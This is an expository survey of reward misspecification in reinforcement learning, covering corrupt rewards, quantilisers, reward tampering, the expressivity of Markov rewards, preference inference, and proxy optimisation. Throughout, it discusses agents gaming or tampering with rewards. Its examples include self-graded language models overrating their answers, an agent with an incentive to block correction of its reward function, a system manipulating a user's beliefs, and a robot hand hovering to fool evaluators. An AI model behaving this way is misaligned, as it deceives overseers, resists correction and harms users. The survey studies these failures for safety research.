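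Let M and m be the most and the least any policy could earn in the original world. The most any policy could earn in the mirror image is t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy, choosing the world where it is largest gives the theorem.

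Some error remains even when corruption is rare. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers rewards that are uncorrupted with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chosen by an adversary. It constructs two processes whose observed rewards have identical distributions but whose true values differ by an amount of order √ε, so no amount of data can reduce the error below that level. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adds false reports of the state, a problem that Everitt and colleagues had left open. In both models, corruption occurs at random times, which is easier to handle than a shower that gives the wrong reward every time.

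### Assumptions that restore learning

The theorem allows any relation between observed and intended reward, so an agent can learn only if something restricts that relation. A simple limit on how far the two can differ would exclude the shower and the boat race, where the difference is large. Everitt and colleagues instead limit how many states are corrupt. They assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that at most *k* of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

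This is not enough by itself, even if the agent can reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find high rewards in many places. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle in a corrupt state, and so may one that treats observed rewards as evidence about the intended reward and maximises its expected value. If there are *n* risky states and at most two are corrupt, either agent can suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 when n is 100. Whichever state the second agent comes to prefer, there is another world in the class where it would observe the same rewards but that state would be the worst. This agent is an idealised version of the robot in CIRL, so uncertainty about the reward does not protect a robot that cannot check its evidence.

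The robot needs information about a state from outside that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose people in the kitchen tell the robot that standing in the shower is worth 0, but in the shower it observes a reward of 1. If at most one room is corrupt, the robot cannot tell which report is correct. A third report from the hallway resolves this, because at most one of the three can be wrong, so the value that two of them agree on is correct. When at most k states are corrupt, the robot can learn the intended reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2k different states. Its average regret then falls to zero over time.

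Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only when there is no corruption, because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Stories can meet it because people can tell them almost anywhere about almost anything, and careful human evaluations given in the laboratory can meet it too. CIRL falls in between, because a person's action mainly reveals the value of states that are easy to reach. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that, in one state, always perceives the human as trying to stay there. The robot cannot tell whether the human wants to stay or wants to leave and is being misperceived, because both explanations predict the same observations. If it considers misperception less likely, it stays there forever.

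The voting argument works for faults that depend on where the robot is. If people are wrong about showers in every room, the majority is wrong too. Everitt and colleagues accept that this kind of human error needs different assumptions.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to training neural networks. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score. The score must reflect the action's long-term consequences, so the method relies on a supervisor who can foresee them.

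Suppose the correct score is 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives on that step. In ordinary training, pressing earns 10 and working earns 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that presses with probability *p* receives an average of 1 + 10p when it asks about working and 10p when it asks about pressing. Working therefore scores 1 more on average, whatever *p* is. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is then the same as it would be without corruption.

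The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every score. If the button raised only the scores for questions about the button, pressing would score 10*p* on average and working would score 1, so training would favour pressing once *p* exceeded 0.1.

### Picking at random from the best options

When nobody can supply independent feedback, an agent can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantiliser to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings even if this causes a crash.

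A quantiliser starts from a base distribution P over actions, such as what people ordinarily do. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction *q* of the base probability, and picks among them in proportion to P. In the formula that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives, an action above the cut-off has probability P(a)/q, and one below it has probability 0. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any measure of harm c(a) that is never negative,

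expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under P.

If people cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent causes one at most once in 10,000. A maximiser might cause one every time, if crashes earn the highest reward. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, but only if the base distribution is rarely harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where such trusted distributions come from. The bound also weakens with each separate choice. An agent that quantilises separately at each of ten steps, with q = 0.1, can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

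Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states. Their agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They assume that high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states reach this threshold. If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least about 3 per cent of states then qualify, and at most about one in thirty of those is corrupt. The agent's average regret is at most about 0.06, whereas an agent that maximises observed reward could lose nearly all the available true reward.

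How well randomising works depends on whether the agent randomises over actions or states. If a hundred actions lead to the corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, but an agent that picks one of the two states at random reaches the good state half the time.

In a small grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a standard learner earned an average intended reward of about 0.01, while quantilisers earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilisers averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. High rewards were scarce in these grids, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. Everitt and colleagues also extend the method to environments where an agent cannot stay in one place, but that version is impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

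Later writers disagree about how useful such restraint is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that optimising a proxy weakly enough can improve on current performance, even if the proxy carries very little information about the intended reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It suggests instead training agents to optimise only over a short horizon and relying on human approval to account for longer-term effects.

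### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

The corruption function covers two failures that need different fixes. The boat that circled for power-ups exploited a badly chosen score, which its designers could fix by writing a better one. An agent that rewrites the score in memory would do so however well the score was chosen, so its designers have to remove either its access to the signal or its reason to interfere. The second failure is reward tampering, which some writers call wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

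Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the line between them "somewhat imprecise". Suppose the vacuum robot can tape over its dirt sensor. If the state records whether the sensor is taped over, a reward function can penalise taping it, and leaving out that penalty is an ordinary mistake in writing the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls a similar boundary, between flawed rewards and flawed environments, "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

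*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a condition under which tampering always earns more expected reward than honest work. Suppose observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, some tampering action always yields 1, and honest work yields at most 0.8 on average. Each step of honest work then yields at least 0.2 less on average than tampering, and no later reward can make up the difference because tampering already earns the maximum at every step. This holds for any discount factor.

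They also trained two small language models that graded their own answers. On summarisation, the models overrated their answers by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was their reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not. Decoupling the grade from the reward therefore removed less than half of the overrating in summarisation, but nearly all of it in arithmetic and film review classification.

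*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that in most research on the subject, exploiting the signal is the best policy, and the only question is whether the agent discovers it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that agents move from gaming an evaluation to undermining it once they pass a capability threshold.

### When an agent has a reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived is tampering with the input. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent either kind of tampering. To describe them, someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions people expect it to work.

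They analyse the agent's reasons with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence its reward function only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through the reward function, to the reward it maximises. The agent may lack such a reason even when the path exists.

In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects this function, and stepping on certain tiles switches the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The optimal behaviour depends on what the agent maximises.

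| What the agent maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will observe | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward, inferred from the user | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
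| The reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that judges future states by its current reward function gains nothing from changing that function to raise its future rewards. But if it foresees that a correction to the reward function will change its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction. Planning as if the reward function will not change removes this reason, provided that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function does not itself affect the world. The second condition fails if, for instance, other agents read the reward function to decide whether to cooperate.

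Inferring the intended reward, as in CIRL, lets an agent plan for corrections in advance. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may also give the agent a reason to interrogate the user by force. One remedy for input tampering is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera can still believe that no diamond is there. The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs. None of these designs supplies a good reward function.

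*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. When the agent has a new experience, the method simulates further training with and without it. It then scores both policies by the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. If that estimate is always within ε of the intended return, accepting an experience can lower the intended return by at most 2ε, since each of the two scores may be wrong by ε. This limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could add up.

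The method performed about as well as training on the intended reward in four grid tasks, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and in three simulated robot-control tasks. But it needs initial data free of reward hacking, so that the agent's first estimates favour the intended task. For the robot-control tasks, this data came from random behaviour. For the grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues built versions with no opportunity to cheat, which designers can do only for exploits they already know about.

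## Whether the intended reward can be written down or inferred

Every definition so far assumes that some reward function R captures what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the robot does not know R, and with a faulty sensor it receives inaccurate readings of R, but R exists in both models. If no reward function captures what people want, regret relative to the intended reward is undefined. If one does but no evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives, designers cannot train for it or check a policy against it.

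Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first assumption the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, states it as the claim that all our goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who writes a reward to convey a task to a learning agent. The reward must be Markov, which means that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, and the rankings may leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses the task if its returns match every comparison the designer has made. Abel and colleagues found tasks of all three kinds that no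 Markov reward expresses.

One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. It could describe a cleaning robot that alternates between a kitchen and a bathroom, using either a red or a blue cloth in each. The owner doesn't mind which cloth goes with which room, as long as the robot never uses the same one in both. Let k be the discounted total reward the robot earns in the kitchen with a given cloth, and b the corresponding total for the bathroom.

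| Kitchen | Bathroom | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | k(red) + b(blue) | Yes |
| Blue | Red | k(blue) + b(red) | Yes |
| Red | Red | k(red) + b(red) | No |
| Blue | Blue | k(blue) + b(blue) | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to k(red) + k(blue) + b(red) + b(blue), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no Markov reward can satisfy this condition.

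The difficulty is that when the robot reaches the bathroom, the state does not record which cloth it used in the kitchen. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses the same pattern and shows that it can be expressed with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks past events and changes the reward accordingly. Here the machine would only have to store the last cloth and give a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. Similarly, Markov rewards cannot express the instruction "always move in the same direction", since a grid position does not record which way the agent went before.

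A second kind of failure is less troubling. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they earn the same return under every reward, so no reward can accept one and reject the other. But this difference never affects what happens in the world.

Some tasks can be expressed as a reward only if the designer doesn't require all acceptable policies to score equally. Suppose the cloths' owner objects only to blue in both rooms. If the other three policies must tie for best, then k(red) = k(blue) and b(red) = b(blue), so the forbidden policy ties with them. If they only have to score higher than the forbidden policy, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue in each room is enough.

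Designers can check whether a reward can express a task before they train anything. Because the return is linear in the reward, requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown reward values, with the occupancy measures as coefficients. Abel and colleagues solve these inequalities by linear programming, which either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The method runs in polynomial time, but the designer must know the environment. Some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately, but not by a single reward across all of them. In random tests on environments with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks under nearly every setting they tried. Such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

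A designer who cares only about the single best policy faces no such limit. As Skalse and colleagues observe, any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state can be made optimal by giving a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this too weak a test, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the result depends on how the reward ranks the other policies. Writing such a reward also requires knowing in advance what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what the designer hoped training would discover.

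### When a reward function exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the other end and ask what preferences must be like for a reward to exist. They consider a person who compares probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

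- Completeness: given any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

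Preferences meet these four conditions exactly when some utility function *u* over histories ranks distributions by its expected value. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If the same step *t* comes before two histories, it must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. All five conditions hold if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* such that

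u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The discount can vary from step to step, so one theorem covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

The cloth task breaks the fifth condition, which lets an earlier step shrink a preference but never reverse it. The owner prefers blue in the bathroom after red in the kitchen, but prefers red in the bathroom after blue in the kitchen.

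If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. This takes memory, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward. If preferences break one of the first four conditions, no utility function represents them, however much the agent remembers.

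| What the person wants | Reward on the original state | Reward on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Different cloths in the two rooms | None | Exists; the agent must remember the last cloth |
| A second million to count for less than the first | None | Exists; the agent must remember the running total |
| The highest possible expected return for whichever of two people does worse | None | None; breaks independence |
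| Speed, with expected energy use below a limit | None | None; breaks independence |
| Two options left unranked | None | None; breaks completeness |

The second row concerns risk. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists represent this preference with a utility function that grows more slowly as the total rises. If utility is the square root of the total, for example, the certain sum is worth 949 and the gamble 707. Skalse and Abate ask whether a designer can replace a Markov reward with another whose trajectory totals are transformed in this way. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory alike, one set of trajectory totals is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no such replacement exists at those discount factors, because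 whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, and the state may not record this.

Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can reproduce a desired ranking of policies over several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a robot can help Ann or Ben at each step, and each step of help is worth 1 to the person who gets it. At a discount factor of 0.9, always helping the same person gives that person a return of 10 and the other 0. Tossing a coin at each step to decide whom to help gives each an expected return of 5. A designer who wants to maximise the lower of the two returns ranks the coin-tossing policy first. Under any weighted sum, that policy's score is the average of the other two policies' scores, so it cannot rank above both.

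The limit on energy use fails for a related reason. Suppose a taxi should save as much time as possible while its expected energy use stays at or below 5 units. Route A uses 5 units and saves one minute. Route B uses 6 units and saves three minutes, but it breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the choice is between two coin flips, one between A and staying parked, the other between B and staying parked. Staying parked uses no energy and saves no time, so the gambles use 2.5 and 3 units on average and save 0.5 and 1.5 minutes. Both meet the limit, so the gamble with B is better, which means that mixing the same third option into both routes has reversed the preference.

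A defender of reward functions can reply that the limit stands in for a price on energy, and that a designer who knew the price would state it instead. That is often true of taxis, but it is less convincing for fairness between Ann and Ben, where the designer may mean exactly what the rule says. In either case, a missing reward function does not prevent training, because researchers have built algorithms for objectives with priorities, constraints and aversion to risk. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the two acceptable ones in the cloth task.

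Skalse and Abate identify another class of tasks, which they call modal because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent need not return, but it must not lose the ability to. In a known environment an ordinary reward can express this, for instance by penalising every state from which there is no way back, but someone has to work out which states those are, and they change with the environment. No single reward expresses such a task in every environment. The difficulty in any one environment is therefore the work of analysing it, which reinforcement learning exists largely to avoid.

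### Incomplete, changing and conflicting preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) starts from the last row of the table. The paper describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, and it may well not. The paper also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

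Another objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health or honesty, so preferences are not basic. A score records the resulting preference but not the reasons for it. A system that has only the scores therefore has little basis for predicting how someone would judge a new kind of option.

Bowling and colleagues answer a related objection, that psychologists have shown people to be irrational, by separating people's goals from how well they pursue them. This reply does not help with completeness, because there the goal itself has a gap. A better defence is that most systems have narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

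A general assistant that maximised the sum of many such narrow rewards, one for each request, would gain by steering people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within each sequence of requests and none between different sequences, so that it has no reason to prefer one sequence to another. They add that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

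Preferences can also change, and the system may change them. In CIRL, the parameter θ, which determines the human's reward, stays constant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it vary. In the paper's dynamic reward MDP, θ represents the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, and each action can alter both the world and θ. The same step can therefore have different values under the original θ and the changed θ′.

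In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before he believes in them, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once they have turned him into a believer, he rates each further one at +100. If each step counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over three or more steps the best policy is to convert him. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this. But if Bob starts as a believer, then under the same rule the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers.

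Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts, and find a fault in each.

| What the system maximises | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | Pays the system to make the person easier to please |
| Reward as the person judges it at the end | Ignores all earlier views, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Reward as the person judged it at the start | Can lock in early views, or satisfy an old ambition at the cost of lasting unhappiness |
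| Reward by the views the person would have held without the system | Gives up on helping the person's views improve, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Reward at each moment, with no influence on the person's views allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Only the immediate reward | Still permits quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of views chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
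| Only improvements on inaction by every view the person could come to hold | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

One reply is to include θ in the state, so that a single reward function can assign a value to every combination of world and person. Carroll and colleagues agree that this works mathematically. But the designer still has to decide whether today's Bob or the converted Bob sets those values, and the formal model provides no way to choose. The same numbers that describe Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories could also describe a hard course of study that he at first resents and later treasures, which is influence many people would welcome. Changing preferences are therefore a problem mainly because people have to decide what the reward should express, and less because no reward can express them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage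 to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

Differences between people raise the same kind of choice. Skalse and Abate compare their result on weighted sums to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which supports adding up individual utilities under certain conditions, but neither theorem supplies the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not aggregate preferences at all. They want many systems, each following standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on. A defender of the definition can accept much of this, because an agreed standard can enter a reward function as a term or a penalty. R then represents the standard instead of anyone's private wishes.

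### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

Even if R exists and stays fixed, someone has to find it. Suppose a learner watches a person do the vacuum robot's job, and the person cleans the floor once and stops. This behaviour is optimal if the reward is 1 for each step with a clean floor. It is also optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, or if it is 1 per pickup with a penalty of 1 or 100 for each dump.

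Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, draw on earlier work by Amin and Singh to sort these ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as the scale of the reward. Observing optimal behaviour in sufficiently varied environments removes the rest, which is possible in principle but takes time and money. For example, a person offered a payment worth 10 to tip the dirt back out will accept if the penalty for doing so is 1 and refuse if it is 100, so their choice shows which of the two penalties applies.

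Mistakes can also show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The most common model of imperfect choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β · U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If someone picks tea over coffee nine times in ten, then under this model tea's expected utility is (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β, higher than coffee's. A perfectly rational person who preferred tea would always pick it, so their choices wouldn't show how strong the preference was.

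In a decision process, the same calculation gives the differences in long-run value between the actions in each state. It leaves one number per state unknown, just as reward shaping lets us choose a potential for each state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that noisy choices of this kind determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. So a learner that knows β and has the right model of the person can recover everything about R that affects the ranking of policies in that process.

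### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that does not know how a person turns wants into actions. They call this link the planner, *p*. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and weakness of will. They model the person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function, but the learner observes only the policy π = p(R).

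For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. For example, if Maya sets her alarm each evening for six the next morning and then presses snooze until eight, her behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner.

| Reading | What Maya wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
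| Ordinary | To get up at six | Gives in to temptation in the morning |
| Fully rational | To set the alarm and then lie in | Always takes the best action |
| Fully anti-rational | Neither to set the alarm nor to lie in | Always takes the worst action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts by reflex |

All four readings predict the same actions, and more observation cannot separate them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The fully rational reading always exists, because any behaviour is optimal under a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the signs of that reward and of the planner gives the fully anti-rational reading.

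The practical danger is that a system that misreads people's behaviour will pursue the wrong reward very competently. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards also applies when behaviour, rather than observations, is misleading, so no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Given the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour, a short program can apply the planner to the reward and obtain π. Another short program can turn π into the fully rational reading, the anti-rational reading that reverses it, or the indifferent reading, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. The ordinary reading also has a mirror image, with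 the signs of both planner and reward reversed, that takes almost no extra code.

These results hold only up to a constant number of bits, which depends on the programming language. That constant can matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. So the proofs do not rule out a simplicity rule favouring the ordinary reading over its mirror image.

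The other three readings are a greater threat if the ordinary one is much more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this without proving it. In one experiment, people were reminded of the last digits of their social security number, and those digits influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases has to include the size of every such effect. It also has to specify which effects count as biases, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The behaviour doesn't contain that information, so under a simplicity rule it adds to the complexity of the ordinary reading.

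### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Yet people infer one another's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Without such assumptions, it is impossible to infer preferences from behaviour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as one reason why human values are so hard to specify and why developers may settle for a simplified version of them.

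Asking Maya what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. Treating it as sincere and well informed is an assumption, though usually a sensible one.

Boltzmann rationality is also an assumption, and it is strong enough to yield a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong. If Maya presses snooze on nine mornings out of ten, the model assigns lying in a reward about 2.2/β higher than getting up. Observing more mornings like these makes the estimate more certain but doesn't correct a systematic bias in her choices, because only random noise averages out. Researchers can add known biases to the model, but they may miss some. They can also try to learn the biases from data, but this brings back the original ambiguity unless something limits what the biases can be.

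Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to limit them with resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power. On this view, habits save the effort of planning, and a decision after long thought is better evidence of someone's values than a hasty one. A learner can then infer goals even from plans that failed. The assumption that people think in order to get what they want rules out the anti-rational reading from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted resource rationality because they thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out and would amount to assuming that human goals roughly match those of evolution, which they do not. The first doubt is about practicality, and the second applies only to versions that justify a bias by its usefulness to our ancestors. A learner that models one person's limits today does not need to assume that human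 goals match evolution's.

People also misjudge what they are evaluating. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened.

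The human belief model has four parts. The first is a set of features the person cares about. A matrix Λ records how strongly each feature is present in each trajectory, and a matrix E records how strongly the person believes it is present after each observation. The last part is the set of reward vectors that the modeller considers possible. If a reward vector R gives the value of each feature, the intended return is ΛR and the feedback is ER. Two reward vectors produce the same feedback when their difference d satisfies Ed = 0. If Λd = 0 as well, the ambiguity is harmless because both vectors give every trajectory the same return.

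Let the two features be "ball grasped" and "hand hovering". Through one camera, both behaviours look like a grasp, so the evaluator gives both a score of 1. A learner that takes the scores at face value rewards hovering. A learner with the belief model attributes both scores to the evaluator's belief that the ball was grasped. It infers that grasping is worth 1, but it cannot infer what hovering is worth, because the evaluator has never believed that the hand was hovering. Adding a second camera at the side resolves the ambiguity, because the evaluator can then see the gap and gives hovering a score of 0. The modeller could also resolve it without a second camera by assuming in advance that hovering has no value of its own.

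Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity vanishes if the person's beliefs, taken over all observations, linearly cover every combination of features that can occur in the environment. Using this result requires knowing which features the person cares about and what they believe after each observation, which nobody can write down for a real evaluator. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement, so that a model of the person's beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows, and if its own ambiguity vanishes. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the features people use, but describe this as a preliminary proposal.

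The method corrects for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs about what happened, but it still assumes that the evaluator's scores follow from those beliefs and from what they want. If the evaluator scored by some other rule, the method would infer the wrong goals, just as inverse reinforcement learning does for Maya.

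## Two common errors in proxies: omitted goals and rewarded means

Designers who cannot write down the intended reward or infer it exactly have to train on a proxy. They usually get most of the proxy right, but it may still omit something people care about or reward a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. Simple models of these two errors show how a small fault in the reward can make the optimal policy harmful.

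### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), study the effects of a proxy that omits some of what a person cares about. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. A state *s* is feasible only if each attribute meets its lower bound and the state satisfies a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C increases with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses more resources. The person's utility U(s), which corresponds to the intended reward, also increases with every attribute. Both functions are continuous.

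The robot receives a continuous proxy utility that covers only J of the L attributes and increases with each one it covers. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until proxy utility approaches its highest feasible value. Its route is otherwise unrestricted.

Neth (2026) gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, and the robot uses the remaining 4 first.

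| Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | Utility | Beauty given up per further unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | None left |

Proxy utility rises at every stage, but true utility rises only while there are spare resources. It comes close to the best feasible value of 6.64, which requires 3.32 of each attribute. After that, each gain in happiness is worth less than the beauty lost to achieve it, and the amount of beauty lost per unit of happiness keeps growing. The robot continues because beauty has no weight in the proxy.

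Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this draining is general. If the robot's changes converge to some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so that state would not have maximised the proxy.

### When the loss has no limit

In the example, the lower bound on beauty limits the damage. The robot would finish with a utility of about −5.7 if beauty could fall to −10, and about −95.7 if it could fall to −100. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, so it cannot make up for such losses.

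The main theorem identifies when this happens for every utility level *u*, however low, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute it omits. This means that, in each case, optimising the proxy leaves the person with a utility of at most *u* if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds in all cases exactly when, for every *u*, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and a utility of at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds, form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a change that goes far enough in any direction must either require more resources than are available or reduce utility below *u*.

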